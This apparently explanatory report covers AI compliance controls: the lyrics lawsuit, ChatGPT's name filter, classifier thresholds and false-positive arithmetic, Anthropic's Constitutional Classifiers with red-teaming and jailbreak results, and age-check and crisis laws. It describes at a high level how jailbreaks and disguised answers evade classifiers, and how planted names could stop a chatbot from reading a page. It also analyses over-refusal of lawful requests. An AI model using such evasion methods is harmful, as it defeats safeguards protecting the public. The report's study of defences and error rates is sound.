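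Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all* reported that the judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued. In March 2025 she also dismissed most of the publishers' claims but let them refile, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025).

When the publishers tried again, the guardrails helped them. They argued that Anthropic had introduced guardrails before the lawsuit, which suggested that it knew users were asking for lyrics. The judge let the claims proceed, deciding only that the alleged facts were enough for them to continue, as Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* makes clear. Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* overstates the decision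 when it describes it as a ruling that the safety features "prove" Anthropic knew.

The publishers have since cited guardrails for a different point. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) refers to Anthropic's "after-the-fact adoption" of guardrails, though the two arguments may concern different ones. A company that adds a control should expect opponents to ask what it knew and when. That is a weak reason to leave the control out, since a company that knew of a problem and did nothing would probably look worse.

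In their March 2026 motion, the music publishers ask the judge to rule, without a trial, that Anthropic infringed 499 songs through both training and output. Anthropic filed its own motion in April, arguing that the training was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). Lawyers argued the publishers' motion on 21 October, and the judge had not ruled by 24 October (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026).

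Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that the judge said at the October hearing that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. Later that month she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. A company could prepare for such questions by logging exact copies, altered lyrics and new songs separately.

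### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late 2024, users discovered that typing the name "David Mayer" into ChatGPT, even halfway through a conversation, produced an error message and ended the chat, as 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect.

A hard-coded filter caused the error by checking the model's output before the user received it, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The filter was hard to evade because it only had to recognise the name in the finished output, whereas a clever request might get a model to ignore an instruction. When 404 Media asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, it still produced the error.

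The filter was also crude, because it couldn't distinguish one David Mayer from another, or a false accusation from a class register. A teacher with a student of that name would have struggled to use ChatGPT for schoolwork. According to the same article, someone who didn't want ChatGPT to read a web page might also be able to stop it by adding a blocked name to the text.

OpenAI attributed the David Mayer block to a privacy tool that "went rogue", in the words of a headline quoted by Mind Matters, and fixed it within days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still caused the error and that OpenAI wouldn't explain why. Brian Hood's name, blocked in 2023, was probably the first. Mind Matters suggested that the people named might have asked for limits on information about them. One of them, Guido Scorza, was on the board of Italy's data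 protection authority.

A name filter is defensible as an emergency measure. If a chatbot keeps falsely accusing a real person of crimes, the company can use a filter to stop it the same day, while retraining would take much longer. But the filter is hard to justify as a permanent control, now that a classifier given a written policy could flag accusations against that person and let ordinary mentions through.

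### When the app and the developer interface differ

AI companies often offer the same model in their own app and through a developer interface, which lets other companies' software send messages to the model. A refusal trained into the model works in both, but a control in the app's system prompt or on its screen works only in the app.

Anthropic enforces its election safeguards, which are company policy rather than a legal duty, through several parts of its product. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes training Claude to treat political views evenly and using classifiers to detect misuse. On Claude.ai, the consumer app, a system prompt repeats the instructions on neutrality, and a banner directs people with questions about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service. A company that builds its own voter chatbot on Claude gets the training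 but has to supply its own system prompt and banner. OpenAI likewise put official voting information directly into ChatGPT, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

This difference also complicates outside tests, including one published before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, tested seven AI services with questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's.

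The nonprofit didn't say in its announcement whether the researchers used the consumer apps or the developer interfaces, so readers can't tell whether safeguards that exist only in an app, such as Claude's banner, were active during the test.

A banner would not have corrected a wrong deadline in the answer anyway. Web search might have corrected it. In Anthropic's tests, two Claude models used web search for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, but in the developer interface the developer has to turn it on. Even official data doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 guides, found significant errors even though OpenAI and Anthropic had partnered with suppliers of election information.

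Meta pointed to the same difference in 2024, after journalists tested how Llama 2, a model it offered to developers, answered election questions. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Meta said the public would use a different product, Meta AI, which sent most of the same questions to official sources. When Proof News asked what advice Meta gave developers about elections, the company cited a guide that didn't mention the subject. Developers who relied on that guide might not have known that a control was missing.

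A legal duty can go unmet in the same way. If a laboratory builds a crisis card into its own app, the card won't appear in the study-help chatbot unless the chatbot's seller adds one. So the seller should ask which controls come with the model it rents, and run its acceptance tests on the finished product. The laboratory should test its app and its developer interface separately.

Usage statistics can have the same gap. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in a one-week sample concerned elections or voting. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day. Neither figure counts people who used Claude through another company's product.

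### Matching duties to controls

Most duties need at least two controls, preferably ones that fail for different reasons. If a user persuades the model to recite a song, a filter may still block the output. The model may also have been trained to refuse requests for a translation that the filter would miss. In the table, the main control prevents most violations and the second catches some of the rest.

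| Duty | Main control | Second control | Gap to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never produce certain material, such as sexual images of real people | Output classifier | Trained refusal, or removing the feature if the classifier fails its test | Downloaded copies of the model that run without the classifier |
| Do not reproduce particular texts, such as lyrics | Fixed filter on output | Policy-reading classifier for altered versions | Translations, and quotations that the law allows |
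| Stop false claims about a named person | Name filter, as an emergency measure | Policy-reading classifier that flags only accusations | Other people with the same name |
| Avoid a style of response, such as flattery | Training | System prompt, with a policy-reading classifier to review samples | New versions of the model |
| Give minors extra protection | Account check | Stricter system prompt and classifiers on those accounts | Shared accounts, and products where the laboratory can't see the user |
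| Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Input classifier that makes the interface show crisis services | Training the model to respond with care | Products built on the model without a crisis card |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Notice in the interface | System prompt telling the model never to claim to be human | Companies that build their own interface |
| Mark synthetic content | Software that adds the mark when it creates the content | Automated check for the mark before release | Rented models whose output arrives unmarked |
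| Assess and reduce risks | Logs from every control | Dated policies and test results | Use through the developer interface that the logs leave out |

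## Setting the threshold of a content classifier

A company that uses a classifier to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, or to detect a teenager in distress, has to choose a threshold, the classifier score at which it acts.

Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent exchanges. Engineers describe this tradeoff with the detection rate, which is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches, and the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent exchanges that it flags.

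*CT0* (2026) reports how one classifier performed at two thresholds. The test used 2,000 harmful requests and 210 innocent ones, all deliberately hard to classify. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the innocent ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%. The lower threshold therefore caught about 132 more harmful requests and wrongly flagged about 20 more innocent ones. This trade-off would be worse in a real product, where nearly everyone is innocent, because the test contained almost ten harmful requests for every innocent one.

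### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of those. The classifier also blocks about 5,000 innocent exchanges if its false positive rate is 0.05%, or about 38,000 if the rate is 0.38%. Those two percentages are refusal figures that Anthropic has published for its own classifiers, and the other inputs are assumptions.

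The share of blocks that are correct depends on how common harmful exchanges are (*p*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false positive rate (*f*):

*share of blocks that are correct = p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)*

Here *p* is 0.00001 and *d* is 0.95. If *f* is 0.0005, about 1.9% of blocks are correct, or one in 54. If *f* is 0.0038, 0.25% are correct, or one in 400.

Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, the share of correct blocks would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half the blocks to be correct, the classifier could block only 95 innocent exchanges in 10 million, a false positive rate about one-fiftieth of 0.05%.

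How common violations are matters far more, as the same two classifiers show when harmful exchanges are a hundred times as frequent.

| Harmful exchanges in 10 million | False positive rate | Harmful exchanges blocked | Innocent exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 95 | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |
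| 10,000 | 0.38% | 9,500 | 37,962 | 20% |

The formula is standard in medicine, where doctors have long known that most positive results from a good test for a rare disease are false alarms. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) applies it to tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. If 3% of defendants do so, a tool must flag the violent ones at 32 times the rate of the others for half its flags to be correct. Pollanen estimates that this ratio is between two and six for current tools. In the chatbot example, the required ratio is about 100,000, and the classifier with the 0.05% false positive rate has a ratio of 1,900.

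Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores doesn't improve the tradeoff. A company might convert its classifier's raw scores into accurate probabilities, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of harm. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it leaves the exchanges in the same order, so every threshold on the new scale blocks exactly what some threshold on the old scale blocked. To get a better tradeoff, the company has to train a better classifier or give it more information.

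### Weighing one error against the other

Blocking 53 innocent exchanges for each harmful one may still be the right decision, depending on the harm prevented. Few people would object if the harmful exchange would have helped someone make a nerve agent and the innocent users each lost a minute rephrasing a question, but the same ratio would be hard to defend if the harmful exchange would have produced a verse of a pop song.

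Comparing two thresholds can make the decision more concrete. Suppose the stricter one catches 95 harmful exchanges and blocks 38,000 harmless ones, while the looser one catches 90 and blocks 5,000. The stricter threshold catches five more harmful exchanges but blocks 33,000 more harmless ones, or 6,600 for each additional harmful exchange caught. It makes sense only if the company considers missing one such exchange worse than blocking 6,600 harmless ones.

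In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that detect when users ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average of error rates. They weighted a percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare and they wanted almost never to flag ordinary requests.

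That weighting is less lenient towards attackers than it sounds, because one percentage point of false positives covers far more exchanges than one percentage point of misses. In the example with 100 harmful exchanges, one point of false positives is about 100,000 exchanges and one point of misses is a single exchange. Weighting the first ten times as heavily as the second makes one missed attack count as much as about 10,000 wrongful blocks. With 10,000 harmful exchanges in the traffic, the same weights would make a missed attack count as much as only about 100 wrongful blocks. A company that copied the weights without estimating how common attacks are would not know how many wrongful blocks it was treating as equal to one missed attack.

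That estimate is hard to get. If the classifier misses five harmful exchanges in 10 million, a reviewer would have to read about two million unblocked exchanges, on average, to find one. Companies therefore usually measure detection on attacks they generate or pay people to write, but real attackers may evade the classifier more or less often.

False positives are easier to check because a reviewer can read a sample of what the classifier blocked. Using another AI model as the reviewer is cheaper but can distort the result. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used a group of models to judge whether chatbots' answers were harmful. Its designers tuned the group to miss few harmful answers, but it still missed 16.4% of them and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A reviewer with those error rates would judge about 1,970 of the 5,095 exchanges blocked in the example to be harmful. The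 company would conclude that 39% of its blocks were correct, when the true figure was 2%. The benchmark's answers came from attacks and were unusually hard to judge, even for trained people, so error rates would probably be lower on ordinary exchanges. Still, a company should have people check the sample before it reports a figure to a regulator.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" here is a written list of the kinds of content that are forbidden or allowed. An AI model uses the list to write example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

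*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a first prototype whose thresholds prioritized resistance to attack over everything else. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of red teaming, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that works on most requests of a given kind. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it.

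For the next version, they first set three limits on false positives. They then tried different combinations of thresholds for an input classifier and an output classifier, and kept the combination that caught the most attacks within those limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on a public collection of real multi-turn conversations. The limit was 5% on single questions from the same collection, and an increase of 5 points on a test of over-refusal.

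They also gave the classifiers many more examples of permitted content, such as high-school chemistry and the chemistry of fireworks. Although these examples contain no attacks, the classifiers stopped far fewer attacks without them. The examples probably taught the classifiers to give innocent chemistry questions lower scores, so the researchers could lower the thresholds without exceeding the limits.

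In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing required by 23.7% and the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it was not statistically significant. The prototype that withstood the 3,000 hours of red teaming had different thresholds and rules, so these results don't apply to it.

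In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a chatbot guarded by classifiers that covered chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants who passed at least one level held more than 300,000 chats with it. Four got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to count, which is help a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could have responded to the first successes.

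### How the January 2026 version works

Further testing found attacks that made Claude's answers look harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request, but the attacks also made Claude less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, respectively. They worried that attackers could find others that reduced its capability less, so they redesigned the system in three steps.

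The first step was an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with its request. It reads the request, then keeps rescoring the conversation as Claude writes. If a request sets up a code word for a dangerous chemical, the classifier can recognise the word when it appears in the answer. This design used 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model had to read every answer.

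They put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It checked every exchange and passed on about 10%. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this cut computing to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier needed alone.

The last step was to replace the smaller classifier with a probe, which uses Claude's internal activity. As a model produces each word or part of a word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per word or word-part, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They smooth the score over neighbouring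 words so that a single alarming word doesn't trigger the probe.

Suppose a pharmacology student asks how nerve agents affect the body. The probe scores the exchange while Claude answers, and the topic raises the score above the probe's threshold. The software then sends the exchange to the stronger classifier, combines the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier), and compares the result with a second threshold. The combined score is below that threshold, so the student gets a full answer and never learns that a check took place.

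The probe's threshold can be low because a false positive at this stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores real conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation.

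The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, so it includes any real violations it catches. If violations are as rare as in the worked example, this share is practically the same as the false positive rate.

Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, which overstates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third.

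### What the red teaming found

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack all four designs, with rewards of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Refusals on production traffic | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
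|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier (the final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is that the final system uses less than a twentieth of the computing power of the older design. Nothing in the table suggests that it is easier to break. But it refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs did, so the probe saved computing power without reducing false positives.

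The evidence that the final system is the most robust of the four is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. If the system were as easy to break as the older design, that many queries would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate, which is better evidence that judging the request and answer together helps. This comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions during the testing, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

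Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic ran the programme, chose the questions and graded the answers. Testers from the British and American governments also attacked various versions, but the counts in the table come from the company.

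### Lawful requests that resemble unlawful ones

Few people have a lawful reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, so a weapons classifier can block the whole subject while affecting few legitimate users. But most legal duties on chatbots cover subjects that many people discuss for good reasons. Even with weapons, the false positives were concentrated among people who worked or studied in areas close to the forbidden subject.

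Sharma and colleagues' 2025 classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam-style set and 26% of those in a set written to challenge specialists. In 1,000 real users' conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% that Claude would otherwise have answered, about nine times the rate across all traffic. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so they may become less common. Cunningham and colleagues say their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, but give no figure.

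Cybersecurity is a closer comparison for most legal duties, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, 6.7% of lawful security questions, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened, and 11.5% of longer lawful conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model given the same job, wrongly flagged 0.3%, 14.1% and 19.7% of these groups, respectively. Kramár and colleagues considered occasional false positives on security questions acceptable, and weighted them one twenty-fifth as heavily as false positives on ordinary traffic.

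An average over all traffic hides this kind of error. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's exchanges are lawful but resemble violations, and that its classifier wrongly blocks one in fifteen of them and no other lawful exchange. The overall false positive rate is then about 0.067%, close to Anthropic's figure. A company should therefore set a separate false positive limit for each group of lawful requests that its classifier is likely to confuse with violations, and test enough examples from each group to measure the rate.

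When a classifier enforces a legal duty, the groups it wrongly flags are fairly predictable. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that filters' false positives fell mostly under physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. Phrases such as "commit suicide" could trigger a filter even in a medical or historical discussion. Nurses, novelists and bereaved relatives will use the same phrase with a chatbot that must respond to suicidal thoughts.

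Some of the 2026 design still carries over to these subjects. A company can use a first check that takes little compute and has a low threshold, followed by a better second one, and can train on detailed examples of what the law allows. It can also match the threshold to the action, setting a much lower one for showing a crisis line's number than for ending a conversation. Signs of distress are probably far more common than requests for nerve agents, so a larger share of the flags would be correct. The 0.05% figure doesn't carry over, because it depends on the subject and the traffic.

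Anthropic's experience in harder subjects supports this. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and it made the margin for cybersecurity larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. Later that month it added a classifier in response to a reported way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false positives, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off. The case for the new classifier was not obvious, since weaker models that were already available could find the same software flaws.

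In biology, Anthropic blocked almost every question at launch, then improved the classifier itself. It rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but it doesn't publish detection rates from before and after the change. Students and patients benefited most. Professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology still goes to the less capable model, because Anthropic can't use better rules to determine whether a particular virologist is trustworthy.

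Anthropic makes the same point about tasks such as testing a company's network by breaking into it. Whether this work is lawful depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission, and a conversation may contain no reliable evidence of either. If a security consultant and a thief type the same words, the classifier gives both requests the same score, so any threshold blocks both or allows both. Laws that protect minors create this problem on a much larger scale, because an adult and a fifteen-year-old can ask for romantic role-play in identical words. The company then needs information from outside the conversation, such as the user's age.

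## Age checks, versions for minors and responses to users in crisis

American states now require chatbot companies to protect minors in ways that many adults would find irritating, and some of the laws also require companies to find out which users are minors. Companies must also respond when a user of any age expresses suicidal thoughts. Both duties require a company to draw conclusions about people it can't see, and even a small error rate can affect millions of them.

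### What the state laws require

California's first chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. A company may not offer one to anybody unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

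If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual material. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that what a company "knows" may depend on what it collects. A company that never asks users their age has a good chance of avoiding these extra duties.

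In September 2026 California replaced them with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires the default settings for users under 18 to turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, and to limit a session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

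The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Large companies will need independent audits.

New York's law with the flattery clause sets no time limits. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) also bans features that present the chatbot's output as a personal opinion or claim a personal relationship with the user.

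| Law | Start | Who gets the minors' protections | Response to a crisis | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | Referral for users of any age | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 1119 | 1 January 2027 for the age rule, 1 July 2027 for most duties | Everyone, unless the company determines ages | For minors in imminent danger, also a parent alert or a direct route to a helpline | Penalties of up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
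| New York S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Everyone the company hasn't established to be an adult | No referral duty of its own; an earlier New York law has one | Penalties of up to $25,000 per violation |

Tobey and colleagues compared twelve state laws, including SB 243, that all predate the other two in the table. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Ten also add protections for minors, which usually apply once the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

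These differences between state laws matter to any company building a single product for the whole country. Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages, while Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that minors will reach sexually explicit features. Connecticut forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if they could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. That is much stricter than a duty to take reasonable measures, because a determined user can draw almost any chatbot into such interactions.

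### Check every age, or treat everyone as a child

Adam's Law lets a company choose between determining every user's age and giving everyone the children's protections. A company that chooses the second option still needs actual knowledge that a user is not a child before it can relax the default settings for that user. Until then, a thirty-year-old would be limited to two hours a day, and the chatbot would not remember the previous day's conversation.

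That might be tolerable for the study-help chatbot from earlier sections, which few people would use for two hours, and students wouldn't have to show their faces or passports. A company that sells romantic companions to adults could hardly stay in business on those terms.

A company can also exclude minors altogether. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the company then has to do only the age check and publicly describe how it checks ages. Excluding minors is therefore the cheapest way to comply for a company that has to check ages anyway, though California's lawmakers may not have wanted that result.

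Makers of general-purpose chatbots probably can't ignore the choice. According to Eichen and Leong, the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, whatever its maker calls it. A chatbot may qualify if it remembers past conversations and can meet social needs when a user asks.

SB 243's extra duties to known minors end on 1 January 2027, when the age rule starts, but the protections that replace them don't start until 1 July. During those six months, a company that chose to treat everyone as a child would apparently owe children no more than it owes adults under California's chatbot laws.

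### How companies establish a user's age

The least intrusive method relies on the user's device. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to ask for an age when someone sets up an account. The operating system or app store then passes an age bracket to each app that requests it: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law treats an app maker that receives the bracket as knowing the user's age range, and the app maker never sees an identity document. But the bracket is only as accurate as the age somebody typed in, and it describes the account owner, who may not be the person using the device.

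A person who opens the chatbot in a web browser may not send such a signal. For these users, Adam's Law borrows the standard in California's social media law, for which the state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in May 2026. According to Eichen and Leong, the rules would allow government identification, age estimates from a face, and cryptographic proofs that show whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" would not be enough.

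An identity document gives an exact date of birth, but it also reveals the holder's name, and some adults don't have such a document. A teenager could upload a parent's licence, so a careful service also asks for a live selfie and compares it with the photo on the licence. Estimating age from the selfie alone avoids the need for a document, but no software can reliably distinguish someone a month under eighteen from someone a month over, so mistakes will be most common among people close to the legal limit.

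New York's law requires a company to offer more than one method of checking age. At least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company can accept a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor. It must delete the information it collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

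OpenAI starts by predicting age from behaviour, and asks for a face scan or an identity document only if an adult disputes the result. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the system in January. The prediction is based on how long the account has existed, the hours when someone uses it, patterns of use and the age the user gave. It may also be based on the general topics of conversation, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. When the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the version for minors. The prediction can change, so an adult who has used the full version for months may lose it.

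To get it back, the adult verifies their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, and OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. OpenAI never receives the selfie or document.

This arrangement may need to change to satisfy the new laws. Persona deletes the images within seven days, which is hard to reconcile with New York's requirement to delete them "immediately". Eichen and Leong also do not list predicting age from behaviour among the methods that California's proposed rules would permit, so OpenAI may need another check for people who use a browser.

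### What minors get

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the version that users under 18 have received since August. This version restricts graphic violence, sexual and romantic role-play, and content about extreme dieting. OpenAI's rules also prohibit the model from using romantic language with teenagers, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. If a student seems to be trying to avoid doing an assignment, ChatGPT can suggest working through it step by step.

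Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations.

Much of this resembles what Adam's Law will require, but the time limits differ. OpenAI reminds teenagers to take breaks and lets parents set quiet hours, but the law will require the company to stop a session after an hour unless a parent has changed the setting. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, OpenAI will have to build that limit by July 2027. A teenager with no linked parent could not then lift it, even when studying for an exam.

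### Minors taken for adults, and adults taken for minors

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults and that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors a week could have received the adult version.

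The 12% is a rough estimate, because OpenAI has to predict users' ages and can't know exactly how many are minors. It may also be out of date, since OpenAI keeps adjusting the system.

Age prediction can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen version, including some subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. One user threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. The complaints don't establish how often the error happens, and OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate.

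The missing error rate for adults matters a great deal because far more adults than minors probably use ChatGPT. Suppose that 800 million adults use it each week and the system still misses 12% of the 100 million minors. The table shows the results for three possible adult error rates.

| Share of adults wrongly placed in the teen version | Adults in the teen version | Minors in the teen version | Adults as a share of its users |
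|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 88 million | 8% |
| 5% | 40 million | 88 million | 31% |
| 10% | 80 million | 88 million | 48% |

If the system misclassified only 1.5% of adults, it would misclassify as many adults as minors. OpenAI could identify more of the 12 million minors by treating more accounts of uncertain age as teenagers' accounts, but many of those additional accounts would belong to adults.

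The errors also have different effects. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version loses access to some subjects and must either accept that or show a stranger their face or passport. A minor wrongly placed in the adult version loses protections without anyone noticing, so few people complain. The harm to the minor depends on what the adult version allows.

### The adult mode that has not launched

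In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The company planned to launch this text-only "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. Age prediction was supposed to keep minors out.

In January, OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously objected to allowing erotica in ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's account of the Wall Street Journal report. Its members argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access it. One warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach", since some users had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

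OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, then put the plan on hold indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from staff, investors and advisors. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

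Age prediction was part of the problem. Even if OpenAI had cut the error rate to a tenth of the reported 12%, the system would have let in more than a million minors a week. Requiring a document or selfie from everyone who wanted the feature would have let in far fewer, but it would also have created a record of which adults had asked for erotica. Neither method would have addressed the council's worry about dependence, which applies to adults too.

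### How a crisis protocol works

A crisis protocol has to detect the danger, refer the user to help and, in the most serious cases, involve someone else. Detection is difficult because people often only hint that they are in danger, as the fifteen-year-old using the study-help chatbot did.

California's SB 243 requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but doesn't define them. Oregon's law demands more once a company has given a user a crisis line's number. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the company must provide further intervention designed using clinical best practice.

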